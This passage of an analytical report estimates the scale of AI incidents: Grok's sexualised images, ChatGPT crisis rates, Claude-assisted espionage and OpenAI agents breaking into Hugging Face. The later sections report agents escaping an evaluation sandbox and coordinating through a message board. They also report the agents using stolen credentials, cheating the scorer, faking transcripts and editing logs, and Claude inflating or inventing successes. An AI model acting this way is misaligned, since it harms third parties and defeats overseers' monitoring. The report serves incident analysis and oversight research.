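3. The standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the sample size. Here it is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or 0.34 percentage points.
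4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.66 points. Applied to 4.62 million images, that is about 31,000.

Allowing only for sampling error, the total is therefore between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The sample also had 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. The same steps give a total of 23,300, with an interval from 18,800 to 27,900. The margin is 1% of the first estimate but 19% of the second, because the second is based on only 101 images.

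A much smaller sample would have been enough to establish the scale. With 400 random images, which a few people could check by hand in an afternoon, the margin of error would have been about 216,000, which still puts the total in the millions. But that sample would probably have included only two images of children, too few for a useful estimate.

The sampling margin doesn't cover mistakes by the AI tool that classified the images. If the tool wrongly flagged one in ten of the harmless images and missed no harmful ones, the true total would be about 2.8 million, and the error of 180,000 would be six times the sampling margin. Such mistakes can distort the counts for rare categories even more. Wrongly flagging one image in a thousand as a sexualised image of a child would add 20 to the count of 101, unless someone reviewed the flagged images.

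Definitions made an even larger difference. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the CCDH counted any photorealistic image of someone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and didn't look at what the user had asked for. The CCDH's total therefore includes some images of people who never existed, and it doesn't measure how many real people Grok depicted without their consent. The lower figure from Conger and colleagues covers only women and was deliberately conservative.

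Even so, the first hourly figure was probably too low. Gomez and colleagues describe 6,700 an hour as the peak, but 1.8 million images over nine days averages 8,300 an hour, and 3 million over eleven days averages 11,400. Oh may have used a narrower definition or seen only some of Grok's posts.

| Date in January 2026 | Newest estimate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% of a sample in minimal clothing | A European Commission spokesman calls sexual output with childlike images illegal |
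| 7 | 6,700 an hour | Musk has threatened consequences for users who make illegal content |
| 8–9 | No new estimate | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 14 | No new estimate | X says Grok will stop showing real people in revealing clothing |
| 22 | 1.8 to 3 million in total | Several governments are already investigating |

X had imposed both restrictions before anyone published a total. The estimate of 6,700 an hour was rough, but it justified the same action as a more accurate one would have. At the later averages, each day spent waiting for better figures would have added between 200,000 and 270,000 images. The restrictions still came too late for most of the people affected, because nearly all the images in both totals had been made by 8 January.

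Outside researchers could have estimated the total number of sexualised images sooner. Bouchaud's sample gave the share, and a commercial analytics company, which Conger and colleagues later used, could supply the number of images Grok had posted. Measuring only the share missed most of the growth, because the number of images rose 14-fold, from about 312,000 in the nine days before Musk's post to 4.4 million in the next nine. Even if every image in the earlier period had been sexualised, the later total of sexualised images would have been several times larger.

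Neither restriction contained the incident in the strict sense. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. Engadget reports that people could still open the images at their direct addresses after posts disappeared.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how much of the abuse continued. They sampled public conversations from 19 February to 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of the 50,041) a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests from people who appeared to be asking for images of themselves.

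Comparing this 3% with the CCDH's 65% doesn't show how much the restrictions helped, because the CCDH counted any image with revealing clothing, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request. They had no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Their figure may also be too low. They had to exclude another 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them. Counting all of those would raise the share to 5.8%.

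The study also found that 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and nine users for 20%. Harm spread across many victims can come from a fairly small number of sources, which responders can target directly.

### What 0.07% of ChatGPT users can and can't show

Outsiders could sample Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly, but ChatGPT conversations are private, and any serious harm usually happens later and elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of a possible mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues put this at around 500,000 people, whom they describe as having risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. But OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning separately, so the number of people in some kind of crisis is higher.

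OpenAI based the estimate on warning signs in users' messages, without clinically examining the users. When a condition is this rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. If the method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, or 0.05%, false alarms would make up about 70% of the reported 0.07%. If it missed half of the real cases, the true number could instead be much higher.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total is 500,000 if the same 500,000 people appear every week, but 26 million if they are different people each week. This matters for severity because a few days of distress and a year of psychosis are different harms.

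The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among hundreds of millions of people, some would have psychosis or mania even without using a chatbot, and some of them would write about it. To measure ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use it, or follow users from before their symptoms began.

The estimate also doesn't show how many people died or went to hospital. On the severity pyramid used for influenza, OpenAI has estimated a level near the base, while families, courts and journalists report some cases at the top. To connect the two, researchers need the probability that someone who shows these signs is then admitted to hospital. Of the 500,000 people flagged in a week, 500 would be admitted if that probability is 1 in 1,000, but only 5 if it is 1 in 100,000. OpenAI can't see hospital records and hospitals can't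 see conversations, so neither can calculate the probability alone. Even with both sets of records, researchers would have to separate the admissions that a chatbot contributed to from those that would have happened anyway.

A more recent figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Gomez and colleagues report that Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to undermine a person's judgment, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

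The two companies' figures measure different problems and use different denominators, even though they look similar. If people have 20 conversations each, a rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations could affect about 2% of them, almost thirty times OpenAI's 0.07%. The change in Anthropic's rate over time is more informative than its level, provided the company measured it the same way throughout.

### Setting a tolerated level of harm

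Gomez and colleagues would monitor ongoing harms against a tolerated level, as banks do with fraud. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm would trigger an alarm, because an alarm triggered by any harm at all would go off every day.

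The proposal has three steps, in this order:

1. Developers agree on common definitions of each harm, so that one company's "risk factors" and another's "disempowerment" no longer describe overlapping but different things.
2. They measure each harm continuously. So far they have published only occasional snapshots.
3. They set limits, such as a sudden rise above the baseline, a smaller rise that lasts for several weeks, or a fixed ceiling for a particular harm.

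Suppose the baseline for ChatGPT is 0.07% of weekly users, and the limit is 20% above that, or 0.084%. With about 700 million users, the count would have to rise from roughly 500,000 people to 600,000 to reach the limit. Chance would normally move a count that large by less than 2,000, so it can't explain such a rise. More likely, the actual harm, the mix of users or the company's method of detecting distress has changed. Reaching the limit would give responders a reason to investigate, and they would then have to establish which of these caused the rise.

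Grok's account posted about 35,000 images a day before 31 December and averaged 490,000 a day over the next nine days. An alarm set at twice the normal volume would probably have gone off within the first day or two, before anyone had classified any images. Since a popular new feature can also double traffic, the next step would be to check a random sample of a few hundred images.

The scheme is weakest when the developer sets its own baseline. The company has usually released the product before it starts measuring, so the baseline already includes the harm. With a tolerance based on ChatGPT's current rate, 500,000 people a week would count as normal. A baseline that the company keeps updating can also hide a steady increase. If harm grows by 2% a month and the alarm requires a 10% rise over the previous month, the alarm never goes off, even though harm is 27% higher after a year.

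The developer's choice of measure can also make the harm look smaller, even if the developer acts in good faith. If its user base grows from 700 million to 1 billion while the rate stays at 0.07%, the number of people affected rises from 490,000 to 700,000 without breaching a limit on the rate. Switching to a detection tool that catches fewer cases would immediately lower the reported figures.

X had the data to notice the surge in Grok's images before anyone else. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he didn't mention the images. A company that regards growth as success may see no reason to treat an abnormal increase as a warning.

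An outside body could remove much of this discretion by fixing the baseline period, setting limits on both the number of people affected and the rate, and requiring the developer to run any new detection tool alongside the old one for a few months. It would also need a random sample of the underlying data to check the developer's figures. EU law already lets researchers request public data from large platforms. Fontana and colleagues requested data on Grok under that law in late 2025, but X refused.

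## An AI-run espionage campaign, 2025: misuse seen from the provider's side

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic could read the spies' requests and the answers from its model, Claude, but the damage was in systems that belonged to someone else. OpenAI has a similarly partial view, since it can see its users' conversations but not what happens to those users afterwards. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and disclosed the campaign on 13 November. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, unlike in the Hugging Face breach of 2026, where OpenAI's agents acted without a human attacker.

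### What Anthropic knew, and when

The main record of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests models for dangerous abilities, added details in sworn testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Date in 2025 | What Anthropic knew or reported | What it did |
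|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Suspicious activity, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack | Staff investigated after an automated alert |
| The next ten days | The extent and severity, as the investigation progressed | Banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations, worked with authorities |
| 13 November | About 30 targets and a "handful" of confirmed intrusions; the model did 80–90% of the tactical work; a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Published its report |
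| 14 November | The model had worked more slowly than first stated | Corrected its summary |
| 17 December | A "preliminary estimate" that the model did the work of ten people under one human operator | Testified to Congress |

The report gives only final figures, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic's first estimate of the number of targets was from its last. About seven weeks passed between the investigation and the disclosure, and publishing the dated estimates afterwards would have taken little effort.

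Detection may have taken longer than two weeks, because Anthropic counted from the first attack it could confirm. When a congressman asked why it took so long, Graham explained that the pieces of work looked harmless individually and formed a pattern only together. As with deepfakes or underpaid wages, responders had to group small events to see the incident.

The number of intrusions is unclear. SC Media took "handful" to mean a success rate of roughly 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. Particle.news' *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage* put the number at four and said the US government was not among them. Targets and victims were easy to confuse. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

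Even an exact count of breached organisations would leave the severity uncertain, because four breaches could mean four victims or several hundred. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a separate case in which criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The 80–90% figure also depends on what it is a percentage of. The full report applies it to "tactical operations", the shorter summary to "the campaign", and Graham to the campaign's tasks. In two examples in the report, the model worked for one to six hours while the human operator spent two to twenty minutes, or about 3–5% of the total time. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and that people had done it. Including that work would raise the human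 share.

These percentages don't measure harm, since a model could do 90% of the work in a campaign that stole nothing. They are more relevant to potential harm, because an operator who needs less human help can attack more organisations.

### Logs that overstate and logs that omit

Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anyone who added up the model's reports of success would have counted thefts that never happened. Its reports differ in this way from ordinary server logs, which can be incomplete but don't usually record logins that never took place.

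Anthropic's logs could also make the campaign look smaller than it was. The company acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. If the attackers used a stolen password by hand, or gave part of the work to another company's model, Anthropic would have no record of it.

Suppose the model reports R successful intrusions, a share q of those reports is true, and the provider's logs cover a share s of the group's real intrusions. The real number is then

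N = R × q ÷ s.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude reported 12 successful intrusions in the logs and only 4 were real. If the logs cover everything the group did, the total is 4, and Claude's count is three times too high. If they cover only a fifth of the group's intrusions, the total is 20, and Claude's count is too low. If they cover a third, the total is 12 and the two errors cancel, but the provider would have no way of knowing that.

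A provider can estimate q by asking the supposed victims to check. Anthropic says it "validated" the handful of intrusions, though its report doesn't explain how. A provider can't estimate s from its own logs, because that requires a second list of victims compiled by someone else. Epidemiologists use overlapping lists to estimate how many cases they have missed, a method called capture–recapture.

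If a government agency independently found six victims of the group, and three of them were among Anthropic's four, then Anthropic would have found about half of the victims, and the total would be about eight. Numbers this small give only a rough estimate. The two lists must also be independent. If the agency learned of its victims from Anthropic, the overlap would be large and the estimate of Anthropic's coverage would be too high.

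The weakest evidence in a provider's logs is the model's own summary of what it achieved. The times of requests and the accounts they came from are more reliable because they don't depend on whether that summary is accurate. Stolen files that passed through the model are also good evidence, because investigators can examine them directly. Anthropic saw much more data going into Claude than text coming out, and took this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material.

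The attackers also had to check Claude's claims, so investigators can partly judge those claims by what the attackers did next. If an operator kept returning to the same organisation for days, the group had probably found something real there. A major success announced by Claude was more likely to be false if the operator dropped the target just afterwards.

The payroll company could face the same problem if the agent's developer called to say that the agent had reported copying all 200,000 records. The company should treat the report as a sign of potential harm and act on it that night, but shouldn't announce a confirmed theft. Its own network records may show how much data left the server. If it was only a few megabytes and the full database is much larger, the agent's report is probably wrong.

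### What outsiders doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helped its partners, but other organisations couldn't use the indicators to check whether they had also been attacked. Wider searches would also have shown more clearly how much Anthropic had missed.

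Anthropic's 2026 report included indicators (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*) but gave no broader figures for the scale of misuse. Separately, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number measures enforcement and does not show how many organisations the users harmed.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were. Graham answered only some of these questions in his testimony. He confirmed that operators had to spend extra time checking Claude's claims, but figures for the average time saved or the error rate would have been more useful.

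Anthropic first wrote in its summary that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original rate was probably hundreds of times too high. The mistake didn't affect the count of victims, but Anthropic had used the speed as evidence that the model was working mostly alone. The corrected rate still supports that conclusion, because no person could direct several operations every second.

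Beaumont also objected that the techniques were already familiar and that existing defences could detect them. Graham agreed in his testimony that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Lawfare answered that the use of freely available tools was to be expected, and Klein argued that the real change was how much one person could do.

The lack of novelty doesn't change how much the group stole, and it arguably makes the potential harm worse, because other attackers can copy familiar methods more easily. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the way of working it described the previous November had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This supports the company's earlier warning, but Anthropic deliberately chose the most notable cases for the report, so it can't show how common such campaigns are.

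The attribution was harder for outsiders to check. SC Media noted that the report didn't explain how the attribution was made and that no government had publicly confirmed it. The Express Tribune reports that Beijing denied involvement. Graham later told Congress that the evidence included the network the group used, its choice of targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese workday and holidays. Working hours are weak evidence of who employed the attackers, so the network and the targets deserve more weight. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

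Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

Responders can infer less from a lack of visible damage when the attackers are spies. Criminals often reveal a theft by demanding money or selling the data, but spies usually benefit from keeping it secret. If Anthropic was right that the attackers were spies, the absence of visible damage by November was almost no evidence that the damage was small.

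None of these doubts was a good reason to delay the first response. The burden of banning the accounts and warning roughly 30 organisations was small compared with the harm of a successful theft from a government, and the campaign also qualified for immediate escalation under Gomez and colleagues' framework.

### Whether the bans contained the campaign

Anthropic said it had "disrupted" the campaign, which was accurate, but readers could easily take this to mean that it had contained the campaign. Banning the accounts fell well short of containment in the strict sense:

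| How the harm could continue | Who could stop it | Did the bans stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The group keeps using the known accounts | Anthropic | Yes |
| It uses new or stolen accounts | Anthropic, if it recognises them | No |
| It switches to another model or works by hand | Other developers or the targets | No |
| It uses access it already has to victims' systems | The victims | No |
| It uses information it has already stolen | Perhaps nobody | No |

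There was a serious possibility that the attackers still had access to victims' systems after the bans. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to additional teams once the first intrusions had collected what it wanted. At those organisations, the attackers may no longer have needed Claude by the time of the bans.

Attackers also use stolen accounts. In one of the criminal cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, an attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, partly to attack other organisations. Banning the attacker's own accounts would not have stopped this, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

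At the December hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the attackers might still be hiding and watching the company fix the problem. Graham answered that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic itself. That was correct, but the question was worth asking about the breached organisations, which Anthropic had no way to inspect.

Each time Anthropic banned an account, it also lost the ability to see which organisations the operator would attack next. If it saw no further activity, it couldn't tell whether the group had given up or moved to another company's model. Leaving the accounts open might have revealed more victims, but it would also have helped the attackers against them. About 30 targets were already known and some had been breached, so Anthropic was probably right to ban accounts as it found them.

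Anthropic could have claimed containment only if every target, including those where the attacks seemed to have failed, had searched its systems thoroughly, removed any remaining access and reported back. The company says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but its report doesn't give the number notified or the results. An accurate status in November would have been that the known accounts were closed but containment at the targets was unconfirmed.

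### A Russian campaign whose known scope grew in 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on spies who were reaching travellers' devices through hotel WiFi. On 10 September, Anthropic described a much wider campaign by the same group, which it calls GTG-20006 and links to Russia. The group had used Claude at every stage, and hotel WiFi was only one of its routes to targets.

Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had taken email records from at least eight organisations. It had stolen a software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out the system's design from it. It had taken more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government authority. The identity records alone would put privacy harm at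 level 3 on the MIT scale, however many hotel guests were affected.

The known severity rose because Anthropic could see how the group planned its operations and processed what it stole, while Microsoft had investigated how the attacks reached their victims. Anthropic didn't present this as a formal change of grade, and Microsoft's report wasn't necessarily wrong.

The provider's view was also more useful than in 2025, when Anthropic gave no totals for stolen records. In the Russian case, the group used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Much of the actual harm therefore passed through systems that Anthropic could examine. The totals would still be more reliable if the victims confirmed them.

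The count of targets remained imprecise. Anthropic's figure of more than 20 organisations covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, yet Anthropic says in the same report that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. An assessor who compared the first figure with the 30 targets of GTG-1002 could wrongly conclude that the Russian campaign was smaller.

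The 2026 report rightly said that the attackers in a criminal case at an energy company "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and didn't list this as confirmed damage. Labeling each reported success in the GTG-1002 campaign the same way would have let readers separate what Claude or its operators had claimed from what Anthropic had confirmed.

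## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026: severity judged date by date

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had to work out what strangers were doing with its model. OpenAI ran the test the agents had escaped from and had records of most of what they did, but it still needed Hugging Face's help to find out what had happened.

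The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network. They used that server as a message board and later to reach the internet, then went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

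### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI published most of the chronology in a technical report on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, gives more detail on how staff handled the early signs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records what the company knew on 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence in hand | Judgement made | Later finding |
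|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the people who later led the response | Agents had been leaving messages since 12 May, and on 26 May they used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run | Agents had taken administrator control of the package server the day before |
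| 4–5 July | The server failed, and responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of administrator access | A server compromise; staff took the server offline, blocked the flaw and rebuilt it | Heavy use by the agents had caused the failure |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server with the known flaw blocked | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | Agents were back on the internet within about a day |
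| 11–13 July | No alert at OpenAI | None | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data and code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible | An AI agent had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials | The models were OpenAI's |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity linked to OpenAI's package server | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym, but saw no link to Hugging Face | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that day |
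| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced | Probably the same incident; OpenAI told Hugging Face | Further evidence confirmed the link |
| 21 July | Preliminary findings | OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented cyber incident" | Agents had also used accounts on other services |
| 28 July | Four accounts on four other services, plus a few from other evaluations | Nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in | On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same model family |
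| 26 August | Full reports from OpenAI and outside investigators | A "warning shot" | In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of concerning model behaviour |

OpenAI's first warning came about eight weeks before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. The 27 June decision came two weeks before the first data left Hugging Face. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, though OpenAI's report doesn't say whether this affected anyone's decision.

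OpenAI also found the break-in partly by accident. The activity that triggered the alert on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not touched OpenAI's network after 13 July, OpenAI might not have received an alert. Hugging Face might still have connected the attack to OpenAI, because the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

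OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. By comparing their lists of stolen credentials in a conversation, the companies established what neither had established alone. The payroll company could help the agent's developer in the same way by keeping a dated list of the passwords it cancels.

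### Why the early signals were graded low

Each team had a local explanation for what it saw: an agent misbehaving in training in May, a noisy security test in June, and a compromised server in July. The response on 5–6 July was competent for a server compromise. Staff took the server offline, saved its storage, removed the shared credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. This closed the route the agents had used but didn't change the conditions that had led the agents to look for one.

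One of those conditions was a set of tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents again faced tasks they couldn't solve, and the same persistent model was again being tested. In containment terms, OpenAI had repaired one affected system while the cause was still operating.

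Visible harm was also a poor measure of severity. On 27 June, nobody at OpenAI knew of damage outside the company, and the agents were taking a test that required them to attack software. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but scanning by agents taking a hacking test would have looked much less alarming than the same scanning by a payroll program. It would have been better to ask whether the agents were attacking anything outside their assigned task.

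Some harm had already occurred by then. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in that made the news, agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials belonging to other people and used them without authorisation to create files and small applications on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

One team had seen the message board the agents used to communicate in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. But OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were not aware of the board or its importance. Their rebuild erased the messages only as a side effect.

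Some invented figures show how much this separation can matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that a group of agents is escaping its restrictions, and that each of three warning signs is five times as likely if it is. A team that sees one sign should raise its estimate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. If the signs are independent, someone who sees all three should multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5, which gives about 39%. With a 5% threshold for acting, as in the payroll company's first shutdown decision, each team could reasonably do nothing even though the company had strong grounds to stop. The real signs came from the same server and weren't independent, so the combined figure would be lower, though it could fall a long way and still exceed 5%.

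OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dating from May, already had sections on detecting, triaging and reporting critical safety incidents. The company later said that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests that staff had no obvious reason to start the written procedure.

OpenAI's two August documents differ slightly on how much of a mistake this was. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". "Should have" fits the record better, at least for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken over a server and that the software involved had a previously unknown flaw.

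### How the known scope grew

Hugging Face's first notice has held up well. The company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether customers or partners were affected. It said it had "found no evidence" of tampering with public models, and reserved the stronger phrase "verified clean" for the software packages it had checked.

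By contrast, the public didn't yet know who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still describing an attack by an unidentified agent system on 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection. The account then changed in several ways:

| Question | Early account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Unknown on 16 July | Mostly one internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for about 5% of the activity |
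| When did the behaviour begin? | At least a week before OpenAI realised | First message on 12 May, ten weeks before |
| What was affected at Hugging Face? | Part of its production systems | 41 servers, administrator-level access to a cluster and four private code repositories |
| Who else was affected? | Nobody named on 21 July | Four accounts on four services, plus a few in other evaluations |
| How many agents? | A swarm of unknown size | About 1,200 communicating, about 700 of them in the attack |

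The Decoder's late-July figure of at least a week was correct as a minimum, but the real period turned out to be about ten times as long. OpenAI revealed the May messages in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from that talk.

Hugging Face published its own detailed reconstruction on 27 July. It counted about 17,600 actions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down by day:

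| 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

This total was hardly larger than the "more than 17,000" events in the notice of 16 July. Hugging Face had known almost from the start how much the agents had done, and spent the next eleven days finding out what they had achieved. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Their number is therefore a poor guide to severity.

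Some corrections reduced the apparent scope of the incident. The agents had broken into a poorly protected application belonging to one customer of Modal, a technology company that rents out computing power. Early coverage had suggested that Modal itself was the second company they broke into, but its own platform was unharmed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face also revised the duration of the attack and its description of the datasets, then corrected its account of the third parties on 30 July.

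OpenAI (2026) updated its disclosure on 28 July with similarly mixed findings. The agents had used one of the four outside accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, but had only read information in the other two. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that agents had accessed during other evaluations. It could find these only by searching old records, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its own logs.

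The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so later additions to the list of damage there were harm already done. At OpenAI, harm was still occurring. After the alert on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI disclosed both the newly discovered harm and the new harm after the fact, so anyone following the public account would have struggled to tell them apart.

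Containment was also slower than it first appeared. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the main model's family had shut down, but six days later they found another version that still had a little traffic.

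### What the outside investigators found

METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the results. In the week of 7–13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

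More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, and within four hours of starting they had a general method for obtaining ExploitGym's answers. They kept going because they believed the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so a large part of the break-in served a purpose that could not have raised their scores.

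This case suggests that severity is hard to predict from an agent's goal. A responder who knew on 8 July that the agents' only goal was to pass a test might have expected them to stop once they had the answers. But some spent days attacking another company because of a mistaken belief about how the test was marked.

The agents also falsified some of the evidence. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the investigators had, contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. All the examples the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also changed some activity logs, but the investigators found no successful edits to the source of the agents' transcripts. Greenblatt reports that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

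That is fairly reassuring about this incident, but less so about using logs to judge the severity of the next one. The count of detected falsifications is a minimum, because convincing fakes are less likely to be detected. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received. That may be compatible with the false output in the transcripts if the logs accurately recorded what the agents had faked. Investigators of the GTG-1002 campaign had to allow for a model that exaggerated its successes, and investigators here also had to allow for agents experimenting with ways to hide what they did.

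METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts as data and agreed the scope with them. The investigators did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. They therefore provide no independent check on the 41 servers or on whether OpenAI had contained the incident.

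The web version, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt says virtually all the data came from the last seven days. The count of 1,200 therefore leaves out most of the earlier message-board activity and everything that happened at OpenAI after 13 July. It also can't be used to estimate what share of OpenAI's agents misbehaved, because the transcripts were chosen for their relevance to the incident.

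METR and Redwood took no payment for the work and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions. Their findings on the agents' behaviour therefore carry more weight than a company's account of itself, but OpenAI still chose which records they could see.

### An exercise: grading the evidence at four dates

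The grades below are illustrative and did not come from OpenAI, MIT or any regulator. They apply the MIT scale's five levels to what OpenAI's staff collectively knew on each date. The last column applies Gomez and colleagues' trigger for loss of control, which doesn't depend on confirmed harm.

| Date | Main evidence | Known harm | Plausible worst case | Loss-of-control trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
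| 27 June | Agents had exchanged messages, reached the internet and scanned the internal network | 1 | 3 | Arguably met |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a server through an unknown flaw | 1 | 4 | Met on a broad reading |
| 20 July | Agents had probably broken into another company | 2 | 4 | Met |
| 26 August | Both companies had traced most of the activity and rebuilt affected systems | 2–3 | 3 | Met in July |

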